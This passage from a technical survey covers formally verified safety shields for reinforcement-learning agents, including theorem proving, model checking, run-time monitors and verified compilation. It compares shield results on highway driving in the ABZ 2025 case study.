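The proofs took three minutes in total, and quantifier elimination accounted for 60 percent of that time. Each proof's step count includes the steps of any earlier proofs it builds on, which is why the safety proof for the three-action controller has almost 25,000 steps but took only 1.2 seconds.

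The times do not include the work of the person who first has to find the invariants and write a script that guides the prover. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) say in *VeriPhy* that the proofs for models like theirs, such as a robot in a corridor, are usually automatic once the user has supplied the invariants. But the resulting two-car proof covers infinitely many states, journeys of any length and all permitted values of the constants.

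### Checking a finite model

A model checker needs no invariant from the user because it works through all the states of a finite model. The tool Tempest uses this approach to compute a shield from a probabilistic model. The resulting safety guarantee has no time limit if the shield must rule out all risk, but it usually holds for a fixed number of steps if a small risk is permitted. The guarantee covers only the states in the model, so a shield for a real car also needs an argument that the finite model includes everything the car can do.

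A model checker can also examine rules written by hand. Bombarda and colleagues wrote the rules of their highway enforcer for Asmeta, a set of tools for modelling systems as state machines. Asmeta can translate such rules for a model checker before the car drives, if every variable has finitely many values. The check can show, for example, that the enforcer brakes whenever the gap is below the required distance, but showing that this distance is large enough requires a model that also describes how the cars move.

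Vu, Dunkelau and Leuschel (2024) use the model checker ProB differently in *Validation of Reinforcement Learning Agents and Safety Shields with ProB*. They connect a trained agent to a formal model of the shield and the highway, then replay and simulate journeys and evaluate them statistically. This can expose mistakes in the rules or the agent, but it covers only the simulated journeys, each of limited length. Prebet and colleagues note that the ProB model also does not explicitly describe the continuous motion.

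### Checking that a safe action always exists

Safety rules can conflict, so that some state has no action that satisfies all of them. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, test for such conflicts before the agent runs, even if states and actions are real numbers. Let $\varphi(a,o,h)$ mean that action $a$ satisfies all the rules, given the observation $o$ and the shield's memory $h$. The rules are realizable if

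$$\forall o\; \forall h\; \exists a\;\; \varphi(a,o,h).$$

The program treats this as a game in which the environment picks the observation and the memory, and the shield must always find an answer.

The rules may also refer to time, such as "do not return to this region within ten steps". Kim and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic modulo theories, which combines statements about time with arithmetic on real numbers. In general, no algorithm can decide whether such rules are realizable. If a rule can refer to a variable's previous value, information can carry over from step to step without limit, and the check may never finish. Kim and colleagues avoid this when the current state and action determine the next values relevant to safety. For an agent at position $x$ that moves by $a$, they replace "the next position is in region $r$" with "$x + a$ is in region $r$". The check then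 always finishes, but it requires a deterministic model of the motion relevant to safety.

Realizability means that the shield can always obey its rules, but obeying them may still be unsafe. An introductory example in the paper unintentionally shows this. The agent should never go below position 0, and the rule forbids a step $a$ of less than −1 whenever the agent's position $x$ is less than 1. The rule is realizable because the agent can always stay where it is. But from 0.5, a step of −0.8 obeys the rule and takes the agent to −0.3. The rule $x + a \ge 0$ would prevent this.

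In the main test, a robot had to find its way among obstacles using a laser scanner. A shield that only prevented collisions often left the robot moving back and forth, so Kim and colleagues added a rule against repeating an action in the same place. The shield remembers a number of recent steps and divides the possible actions into cells. It blocks an action if the robot recently took one from the same cell at nearly the same position and heading. If the cells are large and the memory is long, this can block everything. The table shows how many of 500 test episodes reached a state with no permitted action:

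| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With 100 steps and 30 cells, the robot never got stuck in the tests, but the realizability check showed that it could.

Kim and colleagues used realizable settings for the remaining tests. For one well-trained agent, the shield with both kinds of rule lowered the collision rate from 3 percent to 0 and raised the success rate from 87 to 90 percent. When the shield also picked the safe action closest to the agent's own, the success rate was 92 percent. An agent without access to the scanner collided in 78 percent of runs on its own and in 1 percent with the shield. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to the scanner's limited view and expect that more laser beams would prevent them. The proof covers only what the shield observes,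 and the shield does not observe an obstacle that lies between two beams.

For the car behind, a check over all gaps and speeds would fail, because no action is safe at a gap of 20 metres or less when both cars travel at 20 m/s. The designer would have to restrict the check to the safe region, which requires a formula for that region, as a proof in KeYmaera X does. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their check may be too cautious because it includes states that a shielded agent cannot reach.

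### Deriving the run-time check

An envelope contains statements such as $v := *$, which no computer can execute, while an agent proposes one particular value. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to turn an envelope into a formula that the shield can evaluate. The formula compares the values before a decision with the values after it, which are marked with a plus sign.

The starting point is the question of whether at least one run of the proved controller leads from the old values to the new ones. For the car with a single position, and with the clock reset counted as part of the controller, this is

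$$\langle v := *;\; ?(p + Tv > 0);\; t := 0\rangle\,(p = p^+ \wedge v = v^+ \wedge t = t^+).$$

The free choice of $v$ becomes "there is a $v$", the test becomes a condition, and 0 replaces $t$:

$$\exists v\,(p + Tv > 0 \;\wedge\; p = p^+ \;\wedge\; v = v^+ \;\wedge\; 0 = t^+).$$

Only $v^+$ can be the value of $v$, so the quantifier disappears and leaves the controller monitor that Prebet and colleagues give:

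$$p^+ = p \;\wedge\; p + Tv^+ > 0 \;\wedge\; t^+ = 0.$$

The decision must leave the position unchanged, choose a velocity that keeps the car on the positive side for the whole period, and restart the clock. At $p = 3$ with $T = 1$, a velocity of −2 meets these conditions, but −3 does not because the car would reach 0 after one second.

KeYmaera X performs every step as a proof, so the final formula provably implies the initial one. The prover removes the conditions it can prove for all values. The remaining conditions become the monitor, which checks them for the actual values while the system runs.

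Checking only the essential part of the invariant, $p > 0$, would not be enough, because a car at $p = 0.1$ with a velocity of −5 satisfies this condition but reaches $p = 0$ after 0.02 seconds.

Evaluating the finished formula is fast because the slow step, quantifier elimination, is done beforehand, and evaluation time grows only in proportion to the formula's length. Allowing for sensor errors makes the formula longer. In Mitsch and Platzer's later work on inexact sensors, the monitor for a water tank grew from 19 operators to 100, and the one for a train from 74 to 206, but a computer can still evaluate formulas of this size quickly.

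### From the formula to machine code

A correct formula can still give wrong answers on a computer, which cannot store most real numbers exactly. Bohrer and colleagues built VeriPhy to address this problem. It takes a model proved in KeYmaera X and generates a program that acts as a post-shield for an untrusted controller, using the monitor to check the controller's actions. After each action, the program also checks whether the new sensor readings fit the model.

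The program represents each number by two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound on its true value. Comparing two of these intervals can give "true", "false" or "unknown". For example, if idling requires a gap of more than 40 metres and the computed interval for the gap runs from 39.9 to 40.1 metres, the result is "unknown" and the program brakes. Rounding can therefore make the shield stricter but not less safe.

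The proof is split across several provers. KeYmaera X shows that the shielding program is safe with exact real arithmetic. Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose prover, shows that the interval calculations never contradict the exact ones. HOL4 shows that the program's implementation in the language CakeML is faithful to the original, and the CakeML compiler has its own correctness proof down to the machine code. VeriPhy also exports the proof from KeYmaera X and rechecks it with a program verified in Isabelle/HOL, in case KeYmaera X contains an error. The proofs had up to about 200,000 steps, and rechecking the one for the robot example took 6.5 seconds.

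The final theorem guarantees safety as long as the program reports no violation of the model and does not run out of memory. It still relies on some unproved parts:

- the cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, about 12,000 lines of well-tested code;
- a parser and a translation between the two provers, both written by hand;
- the solver for real arithmetic;
- the drivers that read the sensors and operate the motors;
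- the separation of memory that keeps the untrusted controller from altering the shield.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a small robot that drove towards an obstacle at up to 25 centimetres per second. When a deliberately faulty controller sped up shortly before the obstacle, the shield intervened about 4.6 centimetres from it, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. Each control cycle took around 200 milliseconds, mostly to read the distance sensor. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page on this research, describes follow-up work that makes the method more robust and extends it to more kinds of models.

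For their highway tests, Prebet and colleagues wrote the same kind of monitor in Python without the verified compilation, so the proof covers their formula but not the code that evaluates it.

### Calling the shield only where the network needs it

The formula for the car behind takes a few multiplications, but other shields have to solve a set of logical constraints at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the slowdown in Particle World, where an agent moves among obstacles in two dimensions. With 1,000 encoded formulas, running the agent with its shield took 31 to 40 times as long as running it alone, although the shield changed fewer than 9 percent of the actions on average.

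Their method proves beforehand where the network already acts safely and switches the shield off there:

1. A sampling program divides the possible inputs of the network into regions and estimates which ones are safe.
2. Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks, tries to prove that the network never violates the rules in the regions that look safe. If it finds a violation, the region counts as unsafe.
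3. Another program merges the unsafe regions, because checking a state against some 60,000 small regions would itself be slow. A merged region may include safe inputs, in which case the shield runs more often than necessary.
4. While the agent acts, the shield runs only if the current input lies in an unsafe region.

Corsi and colleagues also tried to compress the regions into a short logical formula, but checking that formula was slightly slower, so they left it out of the tests. The table shows the range over five agents per task:

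| Task | Share of steps with the shield on | Running time with the shield always on | Running time with the guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times the unshielded time | 13–22 times |
| Robot navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

In Particle World, the proofs took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per agent. Corsi and colleagues skipped them for robot navigation to save time and relied on the sampling estimates. The largest reductions were in robot navigation, so they come with only a probabilistic guarantee.

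Testing alone would not have been enough to decide where the shield could be switched off. The five Particle World agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet verification found inputs for which each acted unsafely.

The proofs for these regions apply only to one fixed network, so the designer has to redo them after any further training. The method therefore suits a finished agent better than one that is still learning. It saves little computation for the car behind, since finding a state's region could take longer than evaluating the safety formula.

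### Which method to use

| Method | What it can describe | What people have to supply | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving (KeYmaera X) | Continuous motion, free choices and unspecified constants | Model, invariants and often a proof script | All states that satisfy the invariant, for any length of time |
| Model checking | Finitely many states, with or without probabilities | Finite model and safety property; the rest is automatic | All states of the finite model, for a limited or unlimited time |
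| Realizability checking | Real-valued states and actions, and some rules about the past | Rules and a deterministic model of the relevant motion; the check is automatic | A permitted action always exists; safety depends on the rules |
| Network verification | One fixed network and rules linking its inputs to its outputs | Rules and a range of inputs; the check is automatic but slow | The network obeys the rules for every input in the proved regions |

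Theorem proving suits the car behind because its invariant has a short formula and the proof still holds if the guaranteed braking rate changes. If nobody can find an invariant, computing a shield from a finite model is more practical. Realizability checking is most useful when many rules may conflict, as with the robot that must avoid both obstacles and repetition.

### When the model stops fitting

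A model monitor compares successive sensor readings and reports when the model cannot explain the change. ModelPlex derives it in the same way as the controller monitor but includes the motion. For the car with a single position, it is

$$p + Tv^+ > 0 \;\wedge\; p^+ = p + v^+t^+ \;\wedge\; 0 \le t^+ \le T.$$

If the car is at 3 with a velocity of −2, it should be at 2 after half a second. A reading of 1.5 triggers an alarm. The condition on the clock differs from the one in the controller monitor because time has passed. Mitsch and Platzer warn that someone writing the formula by hand could easily copy $t^+ = 0$ from the program, which would be wrong.

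With real sensors, an exact equation would cause constant false alarms. Bohrer and colleagues therefore test only what the safety proof uses. For a robot at distance $d$ from an obstacle, with at most $\varepsilon$ seconds between decisions, the exact condition would be $d^+ = d - vt^+$. They require only

$$d^+ \ge v(\varepsilon - t^+),$$

so that the remaining distance is enough for the time until the next decision. At 20 centimetres per second and with $\varepsilon = 0.22$ seconds, the robot needs 2.4 centimetres of room 0.1 seconds after a decision. An obstacle that unexpectedly moves towards the robot triggers no alarm while it is far away. This avoids needless stops but gives less warning.

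If the system started in a safe state and every pair of readings since then has passed the model monitor, the theorem in *ModelPlex* guarantees that the current state is safe and satisfies the invariant. After an alarm, the fallback is no longer proven safe.

A prediction monitor can allow for such a case by assuming that the motion may differ from the model by a limited amount and checking the agent's action against the worst outcome. If the velocity can be off by up to $\delta$, the car with a single position must satisfy $p + T(v^+ - \delta) > 0$. At $p = 3$ with $T = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the velocity must be above −2.5 instead of −3. If the model monitor later raises an alarm but the deviation was within $\delta$, the car is still on the positive side. Without a limit on the deviation, nothing can be guaranteed, even between two readings.

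After an alarm, ModelPlex switches to the fallback, while VeriPhy ends its control loop and hands over to unproven, user-written recovery code. Bohrer and colleagues write that the fallback kept the robot safe in simulations with hostile obstacles, although the caption of their plot mentions collisions caused by the environment. The justified speculative control of Fulton and Platzer lets the agent take any action once the model no longer fits. For a car, braking is the better choice even without a proof, because it still reduces the speed of any crash with the car in front.

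Prebet and colleagues found that a full model monitor would have switched off their version of justified speculative control in most states, because the simulator's motion differed from their model. They reduced the monitor to a check that the current state satisfies the invariant. This kept the shield active, but the reduced check can miss an early warning. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 60 metres, and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², although the model allows at most 8 m/s². If the rear car idles for one second, the gap shrinks to 55 metres and the front car slows to 10 m/s. The invariant check passes because, according to the model, full braking requires a gap of only 38.75 metres. A full model monitor would raise an alarm, because the front car cannot lose 10 m/s in one second under the model.

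At that point the shield can raise $B$ to 10 m/s² and recalculate, because the safety theorem holds for any value of $B$. Full braking then requires 40 metres, and the gap is 55 metres, so the car is inside the new safe region. The guarantee applies again from that moment, provided that the front car cannot brake harder than 10 m/s².

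## Tests on simulated highway driving

The organisers of ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods, asked participants to make a driving agent safe in the simulator highway-env. Several groups built shields for this same task, so their results are easier to compare than those of most shields.

### The ABZ 2025 case study

In the specification by Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk, one controlled car drives on a highway where all traffic moves in the same direction. As Bombarda and colleagues describe it, the car observes its own position and speed and those of the four closest vehicles ahead, up to 200 metres away. Once per control period, it accelerates, brakes, holds its speed, or changes to the left or right lane. In the single-lane version, it cannot change lanes. The other cars may change their behaviour at any time between decisions. The safety requirement is that the controlled car never collides.

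The organisers supplied two kinds of agent, both trained with deep Q-learning. The base agent is rewarded for driving fast and keeping right and penalised for collisions. The adversarial agent is rewarded for collisions, speed and frequent lane changes, so it is a much harder test for a shield.

Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025), in *On The Road Again (Safely)*, used statistical model checking to analyse how well a driving agent's safety withstands disturbances, without building a shield.

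### One network with two safeguards

Prebet and colleagues trained their own network for the single-lane task, because the supplied agents' actions did not match the written specification. They ran it alone, with a monitor that replaces every rejected action with full braking, and with a shield that picks the safe action the network considers most probable. Each version drove 1,000 times in each of two kinds of traffic, always from a state in which braking could still prevent a crash. In ordinary traffic, the simulator controlled the front car. In the emergency test, the front car braked hard and the rear car's brakes delivered only their guaranteed minimum. The conference slides of Prebet and colleagues give the complete results:

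| Traffic | Measure | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Ordinary | Crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | Average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Emergency | Crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

In ordinary traffic, neither safeguard had any crashes to prevent, so only the emergency test shows their value for safety.

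### Searching a network for unsafe decisions

A network that always chose safe actions by itself would not need a shield. Prebet and colleagues tested for this with VerSAILLE, a method that turns the formulas behind the shield into a specification for the network. Let $g(x)$ be the network's output for the observation $x$. The network is safe if no observation satisfies

$$\text{inv}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{mon}(x, g(x)),$$

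where inv describes the safe region and mon is the check that the shield would apply to the network's choice. If a program proves that no such observation exists, the safety theorem for the model applies to the network without any monitoring. In the running example, a network that idles when both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 38 metres would fail, because idling requires more than 40 metres.

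Most neural network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but stopping distance depends on the square of speed. Prebet and colleagues therefore used NCubeV, which can handle polynomials. If the proof fails, NCubeV can list every region of inputs in which the network violates the condition. The network's choices are then proved safe for all other inputs.

A violation does not always lead to a crash. The network may brake at its next decision, or the front car may never brake at all. To find actual crashes, Prebet and colleagues took a representative input from each region and simulated what happened next. They did this for the first network and for a second one that they had trained to cope with emergencies:

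| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 2 layers of 16 neurons |
| Cars in the situations checked | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Time for the search | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with violations | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found when the front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second network was smaller because verification time grows exponentially with network size. Its higher crash counts do not show that it drove worse than the first, because the search covered more cars, the simulations started from different states, and the brake assumptions differed. The number of regions also does not measure their size.

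### Why ordinary tests missed the unsafe cases

The first network had no crashes in 1,000 ordinary runs, yet the search led to 538 crashes in the same kind of traffic. Prebet and colleagues blame the training environment for three reasons:

- Highway-env controls the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which physicists developed to study traffic jams. Its cars hardly ever make an emergency stop.
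- The agent's own brakes always delivered their full force in training, although the specification permits weaker braking.
- The simulator seems to start its runs from only a small part of the permitted states.

An agent trained this way learns that it can follow closely and brake late. It is tested in the same simulator, so the tests rarely expose the mistake.

Prebet and colleagues trained the second network differently, starting 80 percent of the runs in the safe region and giving each of the other cars a 15 percent chance per control round of beginning an emergency stop. At that rate, about four in five cars would start one within ten rounds. The new network drove 1,000 emergency runs without a crash and earned an average reward of 16.08, but the search still found thousands of states from which it crashed.

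The shielded first network and the unshielded second network each completed 1,000 runs of an emergency test without a crash. With 95 percent confidence, each network's crash rate is therefore below about 0.3 percent, but only for starting states drawn in the same way. For the shielded network, the proof behind the shield also covers states that the test never sampled.

### The Asmeta enforcer

The enforcer of Bombarda and colleagues is a post-shield that uses up to three rules at once. "Go safe" brakes the car if the gap is no larger than the RSS distance. "Go super safe" is a stricter alternative that assumes the worst possible speeds. "Go fast safely" accelerates the car if the gap is much larger than the RSS distance, for example by 70 percent. On multi-lane roads, another rule moves the car to the right if that lane is free.

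Before the tests, a model checker proved that the enforcer applies its rules for braking and accelerating as written and otherwise leaves the agent's action unchanged. The proof does not cover whether these rules prevent collisions. The enforcer uses the supplied agents' original actions, so its "brake" may not produce the braking that the RSS formula assumes.

Bombarda and colleagues ran 24 combinations of road, agent, rules and decision rate, with 50 runs of up to 100 simulated seconds each. These are the results with one decision per second:

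| Road and agent | Rules | Crashes in 50 runs | Average distance | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, base | None | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
| One lane, base | Go super safe | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| One lane, base | Go safe | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| One lane, base | Go safe, go fast | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
| One lane, adversarial | None | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| One lane, adversarial | Go super safe | 0 | 1.34 km | 63% |
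| One lane, adversarial | Go safe | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
| One lane, adversarial | Go safe, go fast | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
| Three lanes, base | None | 4 | 1.97 km | – |
| Three lanes, base | Go safe, go fast, keep right | 0 | 2.01 km | 49% |
| Three lanes, adversarial | None | 50 | 0.35 km | – |
| Three lanes, adversarial | Go safe, go fast, keep right | 1 | 1.97 km | 50% |

Across both decision rates, there were 210 crashes in 400 runs without the enforcer and one crash in 800 runs with it. The adversarial agents caused 200 of the 210 crashes. The base agent never crashed on the single-lane road, so the 300 enforced runs there provide no evidence of how well the enforcer prevents crashes.

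With the base agent and "Go super safe", the car covered only 80 metres in 100 seconds. The rule makes the car brake until the vehicle in front is out of sight. The enforcer then becomes inactive, and the base agent, which drives badly on an empty road, slows down until it stops. The adversarial agent always tries to accelerate, so it travelled 1.34 kilometres under the same rule.

"Go fast safely" increased the distance the base agent drove by about 60 percent compared with "Go safe" alone, but it did so by overriding actions that were already safe. It improves a poor agent's driving but would interfere with a good agent that had a reason to hold its speed.

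### Deciding twice per second

Bombarda and colleagues repeated all the tests with two decisions per second. The shorter response time reduces the RSS distance, which falls from 60 to about 36 metres between bumpers in the running example. With the base agent on one lane, "Go safe" therefore changed 16 percent of actions instead of 21 percent, and the average distance driven rose from 0.89 to 0.98 kilometres.

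The faster rate did not help the unshielded agents. The adversarial ones still crashed in every run, and the base agent's crashes on three lanes rose from four to six.

With the enforcer, there was one crash in 50 runs at one decision per second. There were none in 50 runs at two decisions per second, and none in a further 50 runs at that rate. This is weak evidence that the faster rate is safer, because the difference could easily be due to chance.

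The enforcer added at most an average of 6.07 seconds of computing time per run, in a setting with 200 decisions per run. That is about 30 milliseconds per decision, including a web request to the program that evaluates the rules. The added time was almost a third of the simulation's total running time, but 30 milliseconds would fit easily between decisions for a car that makes one every half second.

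### Online model checking

Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, describe a shield that checks each decision while the car drives instead of computing all safe actions beforehand. The agent ranks its actions, and the shield copies the observed traffic into a formal model. Starting with the highest-ranked action, a model checker searches for a way the action could violate the safety requirement. The car performs the first action for which the search finds no violation.

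The search is short because it runs only from the current state to the next decision. Tran and colleagues argue that looking one cycle ahead is enough because the shield will check again then.

In the highway tests, the time to collision with any other vehicle must never fall below two seconds. Time to collision is the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they approach each other. The threshold follows Japanese and United Nations safety guidelines, which treat two seconds as the boundary for emergency action.

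However, a car that meets this requirement in one cycle may be unable to meet it in the next. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s with 26 metres between their centres, and the agent wants to idle for a second. Even if the model has the front car brake at 8 m/s² throughout, the cars end the second with 22 metres between their centres and 17 metres between their bumpers. The gap is then closing at 8 m/s, so the time to collision is 2.1 seconds and the requirement allows idling. But full braking now requires 36 metres between the centres. If the front car keeps braking, the rear car can no longer avoid it. The condition of Prebet and colleagues would have blocked idling here.

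A one-cycle search would be enough if the shield instead required the next state to lie in the safe region.

Tran and colleagues tested several agents on roads with one and three lanes. They report that the shield effectively prevented collisions and barely reduced driving efficiency. Cars in highway-env rarely brake hard, so ordinary runs would seldom produce a situation like the one above.

### Where the simulator departs from the model

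The safety proof by Prebet and colleagues still holds under some differences between the simulator and the model. For example, it allows for an emergency stop by the front car at any time, so it also covers a simulated car that never makes one. These differences make training and testing less informative but do not weaken the shield. The proof stops applying when the simulator does something the model rules out, and Prebet and colleagues found several such cases.

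**Speeds outside the permitted range.** The invariant covers speeds from zero to a limit $V$, but the simulator sometimes produces speeds outside this range, so Prebet and colleagues changed the range in the shield's check. To repair the proof for speeds above $V$, the designer only needs to assume a higher limit, because the proof holds for every value of $V$ and the stopping-position formula for the car behind does not contain $V$. Negative speeds are harder to handle because the proof assumes that no car reverses. The formula squares the front car's speed, so it would treat a car reversing at 1 m/s as if it were rolling forwards.

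In the runs that started from the second network's violations, Prebet and colleagues also tested whether an emergency stop would have prevented a crash. The car braked but still crashed in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 in the emergency test. The proof rules out such crashes, but they happened here because the time steps were coarse.

The cause was that the simulator, highway-env, moves cars in small time steps using Euler's method. In its simplest form, this method keeps a braking car's speed constant for a whole step and only then reduces it, so the car travels too far. If the car starts at speed $v$ and stops after a whole number of time steps of length $h$, the extra distance is $vh/2$.

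A car braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop, so it would stop in time if a stationary car were 40.5 metres ahead of its front bumper. In a simulation with ten steps per second, the car needs 41 metres and crashes, but with a hundred steps per second it needs 40.1 metres and stops in time.

When Prebet and colleagues used smaller steps, these false crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's own decisions remained. The proof concerns continuous motion, so the false crashes do not refute it, but they do show that it gives no strict guarantee inside the simulator. Getting one would require proving the shield safe for the simulator's own equations or adding a margin for the numerical error.

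The full model monitor almost never passed and would have switched the shield off in most states, so Prebet and colleagues checked only the invariant. This removes part of the original guarantee, because the full monitor also ensures that the invariant still holds after each accepted step. With the reduced check, the proof covers the next control period only if the cars move as modelled during that period, which the shield no longer tests. No shielded run had a crash, which suggests that the differences between the modelled and simulated motion were small or harmless in those runs, but this does not replace the missing check.

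Prebet and colleagues conclude that the current highway-env is not reliable for training safe driving networks. This conclusion is fair for networks that drive without a shield. A shield does not depend on what the agent learned, but testing it properly still requires a simulator in which other cars sometimes brake hard.

### Comparing the shields

| Shield | Crashes with the shield | Effect on driving | What the formal method establishes |
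|---|---|---|---|
| Prebet and colleagues, full braking as replacement | 0 in 2,000 runs | 5% less reward in ordinary traffic | No collision in the single-lane model, for any length of time |
| Prebet and colleagues, most probable safe action | 0 in 2,000 runs | No loss of reward in ordinary traffic | The same |
| Bombarda and colleagues | 1 in 800 runs | From 0.06 to 2.04 km on average, depending on agent and rules | The enforcer applies its rules for braking and accelerating as written |
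| Tran and colleagues | Collisions effectively prevented | Minimal loss of efficiency | The approved action meets the two-second rule in the model until the next decision |

The crash figures can't be used to rank the shields, because the groups used different agents, starting states and traffic. Prebet and colleagues tested a front car that braked hard, but their agent was trying to drive well. Bombarda and colleagues used agents that were trying to crash, in traffic that seldom braked hard. A test with both crash-seeking agents and hard-braking traffic would be more demanding for any of these shields. The shield of Prebet and colleagues clearly has the strongest guarantee, and it did not reduce reward in ordinary traffic.

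Its proof covers only a single lane, however, and four of the five driving scenarios in the organisers' repository, *ABZ 2025 Case Study*, involve lane changes. In one, the car must stay in its lane because the gap in the next lane is too small. In another, two cars in the outer lanes decide to move into the middle lane at the same time.

Bombarda and colleagues tested their enforcer on a three-lane highway, but it did not make lane changes safe. It switches off until a lane change is complete, and none of its rules checks the gap in the left lane. It treats the right lane as free if it would observe no vehicle ahead there, so it ignores cars coming from behind. Suppose the car moves right when another car in that lane is 15 metres behind and 10 m/s faster. If the other driver takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 5 metres. Braking at 5 m/s², the other car then needs a gap of 10 metres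 to match speeds, so the two cars collide.

In their slides, Prebet and colleagues call the two-car problem the core question even for several lanes. Their condition could serve as part of a lane-change shield, which would apply it to the cars ahead in both lanes and its mirror image to the car behind in the new lane. But the shield would need to observe the car behind, which the case study's observations don't include, and a new proof would have to cover the time when the car changing lanes is in both.

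The highway shield of Rieder and colleagues, which was not part of the case study, does include lane changes. But the controlled car in its model always drives at 20 to 29 m/s, so it cannot stop behind a stationary queue. Its safety therefore depends on the traffic ahead continuing to move or on another lane being free.
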